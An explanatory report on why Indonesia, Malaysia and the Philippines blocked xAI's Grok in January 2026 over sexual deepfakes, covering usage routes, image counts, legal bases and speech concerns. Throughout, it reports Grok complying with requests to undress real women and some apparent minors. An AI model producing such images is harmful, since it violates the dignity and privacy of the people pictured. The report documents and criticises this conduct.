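# How Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over sexual deepfakes

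## What Grok was doing and how people reached it

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. People were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexual images without the consent of the people pictured. Indonesia was the first country to block it, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. All three restored access within about three weeks, after promises from xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, and from X, the social network it owned at the time.

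The images at issue are non-consensual sexual deepfakes, meaning sexual images of real people made or edited with AI without their consent. The ones Grok published on X mostly showed women in bikinis, underwear or see-through clothing rather than fully naked, which makes it harder to apply the law and to count the images.

A block is a state's order to internet providers to cut off a service. A geoblock is a company's refusal to offer some function to users in a given country. Providers can carry out a block through the domain name system (DNS), which converts a site's name into the numerical address of a computer. In DNS blocking, the lookup fails or gives a false answer, so the name no longer leads to the site. A VPN routes a user's traffic through another country, so local blocks and geoblocks may not apply.

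### Four routes to the image tool

xAI released Grok in 2023 and added image generation in August 2024. Edits that swapped women's clothes for bikinis or lingerie began to surface in May 2025. That August, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on the Grok website. On X, meanwhile, more and more users were asking Grok to undress people, and in late December the habit became a mass trend. By then there were four ways to reach the image tool:

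1. the @Grok account on X, which answers users' requests in public;
2. the "Edit image" button on X;
3. the Grok website;
4. the Grok app.

Most of the early outrage concerned the @Grok account, because it works in public. A user can reply to someone else's photograph on X, tag @Grok and describe the change in a few words. The account then posts the edited picture as another reply, visible to anyone reading the thread. The user doesn't have to save the photograph or open another program, and AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked without any need to trick a filter.

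The people who asked Grok for images were seldom the people pictured. For the AI Forensics study *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% of them were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies someone else had written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for an image.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, described her experience in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors* (2026). She posted a picture of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve and saw the next day that strangers were asking Grok to undress her. She assumed it would refuse, but it complied. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions. Reuters points out that "nudifier" programs had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram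 channels, and they usually took some effort or money. On X, people could make these images without that effort and in front of an audience.

Complaining to the company did little. *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star, describes a 23-year-old student who reported two such edits of her picture and never received a response. A costume performer in the same report had blocked the @Grok account, but that did not help either.

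The "Edit image" button, which arrived in late December, let users modify any image on X, according to *Grok under fire after complaints it undressed minors in photos* (2026), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post. People can also use Grok without X, through its website and app (together, standalone Grok), where they can keep the results private. Those results were much more explicit than what @Grok posted. AI Forensics describes full nudity and sexual acts in both still images and videos.

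Restricting one of these routes can leave the others open. On 9 January xAI limited @Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but people could still get the same kind of edit through the "Edit image" button and standalone Grok, according to a research note from Indonesia's parliament, the DPR (2026). After a further restriction on 14 January, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikini edits, but The New York Times (2026) reported that the app and website still produced sexual content in private. Similarly, a government order that makes providers block the Grok website does not by itself block the @Grok account or the "Edit image" button, which are both part of X.

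### What the January counts measured

Every figure from that month comes from a sample, because outsiders could count only what they could see. The samples differ in the period they cover, the method they use and how they define what they count.

Bouchaud's analysis is the earliest large one. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had posted over the previous eight days, without filtering by subject, and used one of Google's Gemini models to detect whether each image showed a person and estimate that person's age, sex and level of clothing. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people looked female. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

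Two per cent of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed this subset by hand and found 30 images of young, sometimes very young, women and girls in minimal attire. The ages are a model's estimates based on appearance, and Bouchaud does not claim that the collection is complete or that the analysis is a legal assessment.

Reuters examined a much shorter period, reviewing public requests to @Grok over ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on Friday 2 January. It found 102 attempts to have people in photographs edited into bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. These figures are evidence of how readily Grok complied on one afternoon, but Reuters said it could not determine the scale of the surge. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a later search would have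 missed them. The review also covered a time when it was around midnight in Jakarta and 1 a.m. in Kuala Lumpur and Manila, so it was poorly timed to capture users in the countries that later blocked the service.

The figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, and first appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh analysed what @Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted the sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images. At that rate, the account would have published about 160,000 of them in those 24 hours. Her analysis covered only one day, so the rate may not have been typical.

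Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, well above Bouchaud's 53%. The trend may have grown in the intervening week, or "sexually suggestive" may be a broader category than "minimal attire". It is unclear from the two studies which explanation is right.

Some retellings of Oh's count claim that Grok produced 84 times as many such images as the other five leading sites combined. According to The Star's reprint, those sites averaged 79 new images an hour, but it is unclear whether that is their joint total or the average per site. If it is the average, the five together made 395 an hour and Grok made about 17 times as many. That is still a very large lead for a general-purpose chatbot over sites that specialise in undressing people.

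Two later estimates tried to cover the whole surge. The New York Times used one AI model to identify women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether the images were sexual. It estimated a total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimates 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Both totals are extrapolations, and they measure slightly different things, since the newspaper's figure covers only women. But both are in the millions, which makes it less likely that Oh's hourly rate came from an unusual day.

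Much less is known about standalone Grok than about the images on X, because nobody outside the company could observe its output. The nonprofit AI Forensics recovered about 800 items that people had made there, and Wired reported on 7 January that almost a tenth appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. A later AI Forensics brief describes a larger set of some 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. These samples show that standalone Grok would make such material but not how often it did, because the researchers worked with whatever they could retrieve, and material that people share or leave exposed may differ from what they keep private.

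An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented, or even exists, so none of these counts of sexualised images can be read as a count of non-consensual deepfakes. Some of the pictures will have been users' edits of themselves or of invented people, though Bouchaud's finding about who replies to whom suggests that edits of strangers were common.

None of the counts sorted victims by country. Most posts that mentioned @Grok in Bouchaud's collection were in English, and the next most common languages were Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Indonesian, Malay and Filipino are not on that list, although many people in all three countries post in English. The governments that blocked Grok were therefore acting on complaints and on the large number of images visible online, without a measure of how many of their own citizens were affected.

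### Reported victims in Indonesia and Malaysia

The best-known complaints in Indonesia came from JKT48, a Jakarta pop group and sister act to Japan's AKB48. On 5 January its management publicly warned about manipulated AI images of its members. Tonboriday (2026), an entertainment blog, reports that the management gave people 48 hours to take the material down and said it would then support any legal action the members chose to bring. The threat also covered anyone who shared the images or encouraged them in comments. One fan who had made such pictures apologised in public.

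The management's list of offences referred to AI content in general, but the trade publication MARKETECH APAC reported that the management would pursue people who used Grok to undress members. The group's captain, Freya Jayawardana, addressed @Grok by name on X, refused it permission to process any photograph of her, past or future, and asked it to turn down anyone who requested an edit. There was little reason to expect this to work, since the costume performer in Bloomberg's report had posted a similar refusal and said it had no effect.

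Freya later went to the Jakarta police. Her complaint named both Grok and a second tool, Face Swap, according to *JKT48's Freya Reports AI-Generated Inappropriate Image Manipulation to Police* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary. Some of the harm to JKT48 may therefore have come from software that blocking Grok would not have affected.

Measuring bare skin doesn't capture all of the harm in Malaysia, where many women wear the hijab. AI Forensics cites the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as an example of an abusive edit that laws about "sexually explicit" material fail to cover. Bouchaud's count would have missed it too, because a clothed woman with her hair uncovered is not in minimal attire. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the regulator that ordered Malaysia's block, chose wording broad enough to include such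 edits. It complained of "repeated misuse" of Grok to make, among other things, "grossly offensive and non-consensual manipulated images", as quoted in Tanamal (2026), *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes*.

### Dates of the three blocks

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) suspended Grok on Saturday 10 January and summoned officials from X, The Jakarta Post reported that day in *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). MCMC announced Malaysia's suspension the next day. In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC) and the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC) acted together.

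Published timelines sometimes differ on the dates of the blocks. AI Forensics' timeline puts the start of both the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on 12 January. Komdigi lifted Indonesia's block on 1 February, but some press reports give the wrong day.

| Country | Ordering body | Block began | Access restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Komdigi | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 days |
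| Malaysia | MCMC | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 days |
| Philippines | DICT, with NTC and CICC | 16 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | 5 days |

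## The legal powers behind the three orders

A minister ordered the block in Indonesia, the communications regulator ordered it in Malaysia, and the telecoms regulator ordered it in the Philippines at the technology department's request. Internet providers had to comply, although no court had approved any of the blocks in advance.

The legal basis was much firmer in some countries than in others. Indonesia has a regulation that expressly provides for blocking an entire online service. Malaysia's regulator relied on internet providers' general duty to help prevent crime. Philippine officials cited two statutes, but Congress had already repealed one, and the Supreme Court had struck down the blocking power in the other.

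### Indonesia: Regulation 5 of 2020

Komdigi publicly warned the companies three days before it blocked Grok. On Wednesday 7 January, Alexander Sabar, its director general of digital space supervision, announced an initial finding that Grok had no specific rules to stop people making pornographic content from photographs of Indonesian citizens. According to ANTARA (2026), the state news agency, he described the harm as a loss of control over one's visual identity, which made it a matter of privacy as well as morality. He said the ministry could block both Grok and X if the companies did not cooperate. ANTARA also reported that a member of parliament wanted the ministry to block X unless it added adequate safeguards.

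The ministry had already fined X Rp80 million (about US$5,000) for delays in moderating pornography, according to *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*, an article on the Indonesian news site VOI.

On Saturday 10 January the minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that Komdigi had cut off access to Grok. In a statement quoted in VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*, she called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity, and the security of citizens". She described the block as a temporary measure to protect women, children and the wider public, and summoned X to explain the harm and how it would prevent more. X met officials in Jakarta the following Tuesday, according to Polri's *X Commits to Prevent Grok AI From Generating Pornographic Content* (2026), published on the national police's news site.

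Hafid did not specify which Grok services the order blocked or how long the block would last, according to Ashri's (2026) Kompas article *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*.

Hafid named a legal basis, the *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (Regulation 5). The ministry, which has since been renamed, issued it to implement a 2019 government regulation, so parliament never voted on the text. It applies to "private electronic system operators", which covers the operators of almost any commercial website or app that people in Indonesia use, including foreign companies. Operators must register with the ministry before Indonesians start using their service, appoint a contact person who lives in the country, and give the authorities access to their systems and data for supervision.

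Article 9, which Hafid cited, concerns content. An operator must ensure that its system does not contain prohibited material or help to spread it. The article lists three kinds of prohibited material:

- anything that violates Indonesian law;
- anything that causes public anxiety and disturbs public order, as determined by a ministry or agency;
- anything that explains how to reach prohibited material or provides access to it.

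Pornographic deepfakes fall under the first of these. Indonesia's new Criminal Code had taken effect on 2 January, and Sabar pointed to its Article 407, which punishes pornography offences with six months to ten years in prison, or a fine. An operator that fails to meet its duty under Article 9 risks having its whole service blocked.

Later articles set out how the ministry gets material removed and what happens if a company refuses:

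1. A member of the public, a government body, the police or a court can ask for the removal of particular material. The request must include a link and a screenshot.
2. The minister instructs the company to remove it. The company has 24 hours, or four if the material involves terrorism, child pornography or a disturbance of public order.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the minister can block the service or order internet providers to do so. Platforms that host users' content can also be fined.
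4. To regain access, the company applies with proof that the prohibited material is gone. The minister has 48 hours to act on a complete application, but can refuse a service that the ministry has blocked more than three times.

A court can request a removal, but the minister can order a block without a court's permission. Regulation 5 requires the minister to consider the company's reasons before blocking it if the original request came from the public, but contains no such requirement for requests from government bodies, the police or the courts.

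This procedure fits Grok badly because it is designed for material that someone can identify and the company can delete. Grok could make a new image for the next person who asked, so deleting a list of links would not have solved the problem. Article 9 does allow a block for failing in the general duty, but only in line with the rest of the regulation, where the detailed steps concern takedowns. In its statements of 7 and 10 January, as ANTARA and VOI reported them, the ministry mentioned a finding and a warning but no takedown instruction with a deadline. Komdigi may have sent one privately, or it may have considered a breach of Article 9 enough to justify the block.

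Anyone who objects to a block can sue afterwards. On 30 July 2022 the ministry blocked eight sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam, because they had not registered under Regulation 5. Several individuals and a non-governmental organisation challenged that decision in Jakarta's administrative court. The International Commission of Jurists submitted a brief in the case, dated March 2023, about eight months after the blocks began (ICJ 2023). Indonesia's block on Grok lasted 22 days, so a lawsuit at that pace would have had no effect on it.

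### Malaysia: two notices and a duty on internet providers

Before blocking Grok, MCMC sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical and moderation safeguards, according to *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) by Bernama, the national news agency. Bernama says both notices went to X Corp and xAI, but Yusof (2026), in a summary of press coverage titled *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*, says the first went to X Corp and the second to xAI. X Corp sent both replies, on 7 and 9 January.

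MCMC rejected the replies because they relied mainly on users to report bad images. It said in a statement that the replies did nothing about the "inherent risks" in how the tool was built and run (The Star, *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content*, 2026).

This objection is strong because Grok made the images itself, so xAI could have had it refuse a request before any image existed. Reporting makes some sense for a platform that hosts other people's uploads, because the company cannot check everything in advance and can use reports to decide where to look. Reporting also begins only after the harm has occurred, and it depends on xAI responding, which it had failed to do for the student in Bloomberg's report. It works even less well for standalone Grok, because someone whose picture a stranger edits in private will usually never see the result.

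On 11 January MCMC ordered the block, calling it "preventive and proportionate", according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). MCMC said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for women and children. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, later told parliament that MCMC had directed internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms. By then MCMC had recorded 17 reports or complaints, including police reports, social media tags and a report it had filed itself, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

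MCMC cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 against the companies. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* (2026) summarises the section as covering the improper use of network facilities or services. Among other things, it makes sending obscene or grossly offensive content a crime, and MCMC described the Grok images in the same terms. But Section 233 does not give the regulator the power to cut off a service.

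That power comes from Section 263 of the same Act, which applies to internet providers. They must use their best endeavours to prevent people from using their networks to commit offences, as Malay Mail (2023) explained when MCMC reminded them of the duty. They must also follow MCMC's instructions for preventing an offence under any Malaysian law. In the Grok case, the offence they had to help prevent was under Section 233.

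This arrangement lets MCMC act quickly, because it can give the instruction itself without first obtaining a conviction or a court order. The instruction goes to internet providers that hold Malaysian licences and must comply, so it takes effect whether or not xAI cooperates.

The power is also very broad, since "any Malaysian law" includes laws on speech. In July 2023 MCMC asked providers for a plan to deal with fake news, scams, gambling and content that stirs up racial or religious discontent. *MCMC wants telcos responsible for scams and fake news* (2023), from the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau, raised concerns about internet freedom.

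### What Malaysia's Online Safety Act added

Malaysia also had a new law on harmful content, the *Online Safety Act 2025*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, ten days before the block. Fahmi mentioned it to parliament alongside the 1998 Act, but it could be of little practical use that month.

The Online Safety Act applies only to companies licensed under the 1998 Act. A social media or messaging service counts as licensed once it has more than eight million users in Malaysia, according to The Star's *Online Safety Act comes into force to protect users* (2026). It is uncertain whether X met that threshold. In a statement carried by Newswav's *PM department’s legal affairs division, MP back MCMC’s game-changing online safety rule*, the legal affairs division of the prime minister's department gave WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as examples of covered platforms,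 but did not include X. Standalone Grok is even less clearly covered, because it is not primarily a social network or messaging service.

Even for licensed platforms, the most relevant duty was not yet usable in January. Section 13 requires them to reduce users' exposure to harmful content by taking the measures "specified in the code", but MCMC had not yet issued a code. It published drafts on 12 February. The final versions took effect on 1 June, according to the law firm briefing *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). Another firm, LHAG (2026), concluded that the Grok controversy had exposed the limits of a broad statute without practical guidance on compliance.

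The Act has its own blocking power, but it is narrower than Section 263. MCMC can instruct a network provider to restrict harmful content hosted outside the licensed platforms, but only after a user has reported it, as Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) explain. The provider must then make the content permanently inaccessible, according to the same firm's *Online safety in Malaysia*. This power is better suited to removing a particular page than to temporarily suspending a whole service. A month before the block, a senior MCMC official assured the public that the regulator could not directly block people from social media platforms, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Online Safety Act will protect, not control, social media users, says MCMC* (2025). She was describing the new Act, and MCMC still had its older power over internet providers.

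The new Act gives companies more protection than the old route does, through notices of non-compliance, an internal review, and appeals to a special tribunal. Penalties for breaching its main duties can reach RM10 million. But Section 35 adds the Act's powers to those MCMC already had, so the regulator can still choose the quicker route through internet providers. Its separate legal action against X and xAI, announced on 13 January, was an attempt to hold the companies themselves responsible.

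### The Philippines: a request granted within a day

The Philippine order went through three agencies. On Thursday 15 January, DICT secretary Henry Aguda told reporters that CICC and NTC were already working on a block, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines seeks to block access to Grok on child safety concerns* (2026). The next day DICT, acting through CICC, formally asked NTC to cut off Grok nationwide within 24 hours. NTC agreed before that deadline and told internet providers to block Grok, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). By that afternoon the Grok website was unreachable through local providers, though Grok remained available on X, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026).

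The NTC had issued this kind of order before, against unregistered crypto exchanges. BitPinas, which covers cryptocurrency, recognised the error message on the blocked site from those cases.

xAI announced its further restriction on @Grok after Indonesia and Malaysia had acted, but two days before the Philippines did. X had also offered Aguda "corrective measures and stronger safeguards". DICT replied that it expected enforceable actions, not just assurances. These accounts don't mention a formal notice with a deadline, like the ones MCMC had sent.

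Philippine officials also had less evidence of harm at home. DICT acknowledged that it had no recorded local cases and called the block a precaution. Aguda said President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had told the department to act before the public was harmed. Renato "Aboy" Paraiso, the undersecretary who heads CICC, said that Grok might not yet be popular in the Philippines but could be used to make child pornography, and that other countries had banned it for that reason.

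That last argument relied on an exaggerated account of what other countries had done. The only precedents were the blocks that Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed less than a week before. SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026), a story from the state news agency, lists South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union among the places where Grok was banned. But Britain had opened an investigation and France had expanded one, according to The Manila Times' *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* (2026).

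### The laws Philippine officials cited

DICT's request to NTC cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 (Republic Act 10175). Most of that law defines offences and their penalties. Cybersex, for example, carries six to twelve years in prison. The law also originally included Section 19, which allowed the Department of Justice to block access to computer data that appeared on its face to violate the Act.

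The Supreme Court struck down Section 19 in February 2014, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*. The section had let an executive official decide alone that material was illegal and block it without a judge's warrant. The court found that this violated freedom of expression and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. When DICT invoked the Act in 2026, the Act therefore no longer contained the power that would have been most useful to the department.

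The court objected to officials restricting material on their own judgement, and that objection seems to apply to the Grok block, since DICT made the assessment and NTC approved it within a day. If anything, this block was broader than the ones Section 19 allowed, because it covered an entire service with many lawful uses. The government could argue that the ruling does not apply because it concerned the Department of Justice, whereas the Grok order came from NTC, which regulates internet providers and may have its own powers over them. That argument addresses only which agency gave the order, not the court's objection. The block ended after five days, which left little time to test the argument in court.

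Officials also cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 (Republic Act 9775). *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (Delumen, 2026), an article in a Manila university's student newspaper, reports that Aguda said the blocking order was based on this law. But Congress had replaced it in 2022 with Republic Act 11930, which covers the online sexual abuse of children and whose full title states that it repeals the 2009 Act.

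The repealed law had at least provided a procedure for blocking websites. In a 2014 circular, *Guidelines for Internet Service Providers in the Implementation of Republic Act 9775*, NTC required providers to install filters against child pornography. Under the circular, which does not mention a court, a government council would identify the offending websites and NTC would send the list to providers. Providers had to block the sites immediately and were not liable for doing so.

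The 2022 law also obliges internet companies to block child sexual abuse material, so the government might have had a valid basis for its order if it had cited that law. Even then, the law would have covered only part of its case, because DICT's stated reasons included sexual deepfakes of adult women, which neither child-protection law covers. The 2014 circular is also about websites that carry illegal material, and it is not obvious that a general-purpose chatbot counts as such a website merely because people can use it to produce illegal material.

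*PH's AI ban* (2026), a column in the Manila Standard, accused the Philippine government of "bureaucratic overreach" and "Constitutional neglect". Its tone is overheated, but its constitutional complaint has substance. The Philippines had the weakest legal basis of the three governments and the least evidence of local harm.

### The same powers and political speech

Governments have good reason to act quickly against non-consensual deepfakes. @Grok was publishing thousands of sexualised images an hour in early January, and a court order does little for a victim once the pictures have spread. Governments with slower procedures were still investigating when these three acted. But if an official can order material removed within hours, the government can also use that power against material that embarrasses it.

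Critics of Regulation 5 made this point long before Grok. A coalition of rights groups called for the regulation's repeal in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021). In *Indonesian court allows internet blocking during unrest* (2021), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, criticised Article 9 as vague and asked what would happen to a peaceful protest that officials considered disturbing to society. It also warned that the ban on explaining how to reach prohibited material could cover VPN guides. On that reading, the ministry could have demanded the removal of a post explaining how to get around the Grok block.

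The regulation makes little distinction between a service and a single post, since its term "access blocking" covers cutting off a site, closing an account and deleting content. The four-hour deadline for child pornography also applies to material that disturbs public order, a category that officials can interpret much more broadly.

SAFEnet, an Indonesian digital rights group, and Remotivi, a media monitoring group, recorded 127 pieces of critical social media content that platforms had removed or restricted by 8 November 2026 (Alfianto, 2026, *127 Konten Kritis Dibatasi di Medsos, 74 % Dikaitkan dengan Permintaan Komdigi*, in the newspaper Jawa Pos). They attributed 94 of these, or 74%, to requests from Komdigi. Thirty-two items criticised President Prabowo Subianto, and another 32 criticised other officials and the government.

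X had the most cases, with 56, followed by Threads with 43. On Threads, 25 of the cases were geoblocks of single posts, which people outside Indonesia could still read.

Among the posts were two on X that criticised the president for putting out forest fires too slowly, and another that mourned a fire at Way Kambas and the animals there. All three users received notices that Komdigi had reported their posts as potentially illegal, according to the Chinese edition of *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026), a digest by the news site anoni.net.

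The two groups' previous count, from 8 September, had 73 items, 66 of which they attributed to Komdigi. Over the next two months, the number attributed to Komdigi grew by 28, but the ministry's share fell from about 90% to 74% because cases in which platforms applied their own rules rose from 7 to 33.

These figures show that such removals happen, but not what proportion of Komdigi's requests target criticism, because the groups rely on people to fill in a complaint form. Some victims will be too afraid to do so, and people who suspect political motives may be more likely to respond than those who had a gambling advertisement removed. The figures also do not establish that every request was based on Regulation 5. In October, SAFEnet's director asked the ministry to state the legal basis for each one.

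Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official in Komdigi's digital supervision directorate, responded by calling the monitoring part of the dynamics of democracy and offering to compare the ministry's records with the groups' data (Alfianto 2026, *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data*). She said the requests go through an electronic system and can be traced. According to the anoni.net digest, she also said the ministry could not yet tell which 94 cases the groups meant, that its own total might be higher or lower, and that it would correct any mistakes.

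The offer is useful only if the ministry follows through. Publishing Komdigi's complete record of its requests would settle most of the dispute, because the groups have only what people report to them. Civil society groups were still pressing for the data on 17 November (Prayoga, 2026, *Masyarakat Sipil Kritik Takedown Konten Kritis, Desak Komdigi Buka Data Moderasi*).

In September 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the government must give notice before it cuts off access to content. The ministry said it was preparing a public notification system, but had not announced a start date by 14 November. The rule might have changed little in the Grok case, because Komdigi warned the companies publicly and the minister announced the block herself. It could matter much more to someone whose post disappears after a request that neither the ministry nor the platform has disclosed.

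## Why these three states acted first

By 16 January, only Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok. Anyone with an X account could see what @Grok was publishing in early January, and India and France had acted against X before Indonesia commented publicly. Officials and commentators have attributed the three blocks to religious conservatism, blocking powers that bypass the courts, long experience using those powers, concern for children, how little the countries would lose without Grok, and imitation. Most of these explanations also fit at least one country that did not block Grok.

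### The order in which the three moved

Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia, but it had its own reasons to act then, which makes it less likely that it was copying its neighbour. MCMC sent its first notice on 3 January, four days before Komdigi's public warning, and Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC bars access to Elon Musk’s Grok over explicit images* (2026) reports that the misuse continued despite the notices. X's second reply came on Friday 9 January. MCMC, which had spent a week demanding safeguards, considered the reply inadequate and announced the block that Sunday.

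Indonesia's decision may still have affected Malaysia's timing. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday and Malaysia on Sunday, and it is easier to block a famous American service after a neighbour has done so. On 13 January, Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, mentioned Indonesia's block, according to Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026). But he was speaking two days after Malaysia had acted, and he also mentioned Britain, which had not blocked Grok, so he seems to have been defending the decision rather than explaining how he reached it.

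The evidence of imitation is much stronger for the Philippines. Renato Paraiso, the head of CICC, cited other countries' bans as a reason for the Philippine one, and DICT had no local cases to point to. AFP's *Philippines says plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government announced its plan hours after X promised to stop Grok undressing real people. Paraiso said the promise would make no difference: "We cannot make decisions based on announcements."

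His scepticism was reasonable, because xAI's previous restriction had left other ways to use the image tool. But the government probably would not have acted that week without the two earlier blocks.

Imitation cannot explain why Indonesia went first, and most countries in the region did not follow with blocks of their own. Singapore's media regulator, for instance, was in talks with X, according to a headline in the trade publication Marketing-Interactive.

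### What other governments had done by mid-January

The table compares six other jurisdictions. The last column gives the usual legal route to cutting off a whole service.

| Jurisdiction | Response by 16 January | What a block would have required |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The regulator demanded an explanation from X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January | A court order, if appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm |
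| European Union | The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026 | Under the Digital Services Act, an order from a national court, after other measures had failed |
| France | Ministers reported images to prosecutors, who widened an existing investigation into X | Usually a court order, though police can have child sexual abuse sites blocked without one |
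| India | The IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its safeguards and threatened its protection from liability | An order from the government, with no court involved |
| Japan | The Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave it written questions | The AI Promotion Act has no penalties and offers only non-binding guidance |
| Canada | The AI minister said on 10 January that the government was not considering a ban on X | A court order or the telecoms regulator's approval |

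All six had therefore responded in some way, though Canada's response was to rule out a ban. The European Commission's order to retain documents extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to the Reuters story *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (GDN Online). Such an order preserves evidence but doesn't stop anyone making images. The Commission didn't open its formal investigation until 26 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had lifted their blocks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

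The Commission could impose interim measures on X before reaching a final decision, "in the absence of meaningful adjustments", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Those measures would have been instructions to the company rather than a block by internet providers.

### Religion and obscenity law

Indonesia and Malaysia both have Muslim majorities and strict rules on pornography. Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, writes in *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States* that their anti-pornography laws gave them extra legal grounds for acting quickly. Ang (2026) notes in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* that Indonesia has charged both local and foreign creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, under its 2008 Pornography Act.

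In *Grok*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano (2026), a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, calls religious conservatism a "knee-jerk" explanation and rejects it for two main reasons. Other conservative or religious societies faced comparable harms and did nothing as aggressive, and the three governments justified their blocks in terms of digital safety, rights and platform accountability. She thinks the three had political incentives to act, cared about their international reputation, and already knew how to restrict platforms.

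Trajano doesn't name the other conservative societies, but the order of events supports her. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were the first three countries to block Grok, so every other religious or conservative state had left it open until at least 15 January. Turkey, for example, has a Muslim majority, and Turkish users were evidently using the @Grok account, since Turkish was among the most common languages in Bouchaud's collection of posts that mentioned it. Brazil has a very large Catholic population and a well-publicised victim, Julie Yukari, but it had not blocked Grok either. India's government is strict about obscenity, as its treatment of streaming services shows, but it pressed X instead of blocking Grok.

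Her claim that these societies faced "comparable" harm is harder to establish, because nobody had counted victims by country, and Arabic and Urdu were not among the leading languages in Bouchaud's collection. Governments in Saudi Arabia or Pakistan may have received fewer complaints. Iran was already blocking X, so it had less to gain from blocking Grok separately. These problems weaken the comparison, but Turkey, Brazil and India still show that a religious or conservative society does not automatically block a service like this.

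Trajano's other reason is weaker because it accepts the governments' own account. She says the interventions were based "not on moral regulation" but on established policy. Yet morality was plainly part of the official case, even if it wasn't all of it. MCMC complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images, and Komdigi's Alexander Sabar cited an article of the Criminal Code on pornography.

The Indonesian debate was similarly mixed. Mediana (2026), in *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?*, a Kompas article, quotes three experts who each saw a different problem:

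- Wahyudi Djafar, of the policy group Raksha Initiatives, made the same point as Sabar about people losing control of their own image.
- Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher on gender and technology, called them a violation of women's privacy and a form of sexual violence under a 2022 law.
- Ardi Sutedja, the founder of a cybersecurity forum, worried that faked pictures of officials or religious leaders could set off communal conflict.

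Religion appears in that last argument, but as a matter of public order. The article also recalls a recent scandal in Semarang, where a student used AI to make pornographic images of teachers, pupils and former pupils of his old school. Indonesians with no religious objection to bikinis could still understand from such a case how Grok might harm someone.

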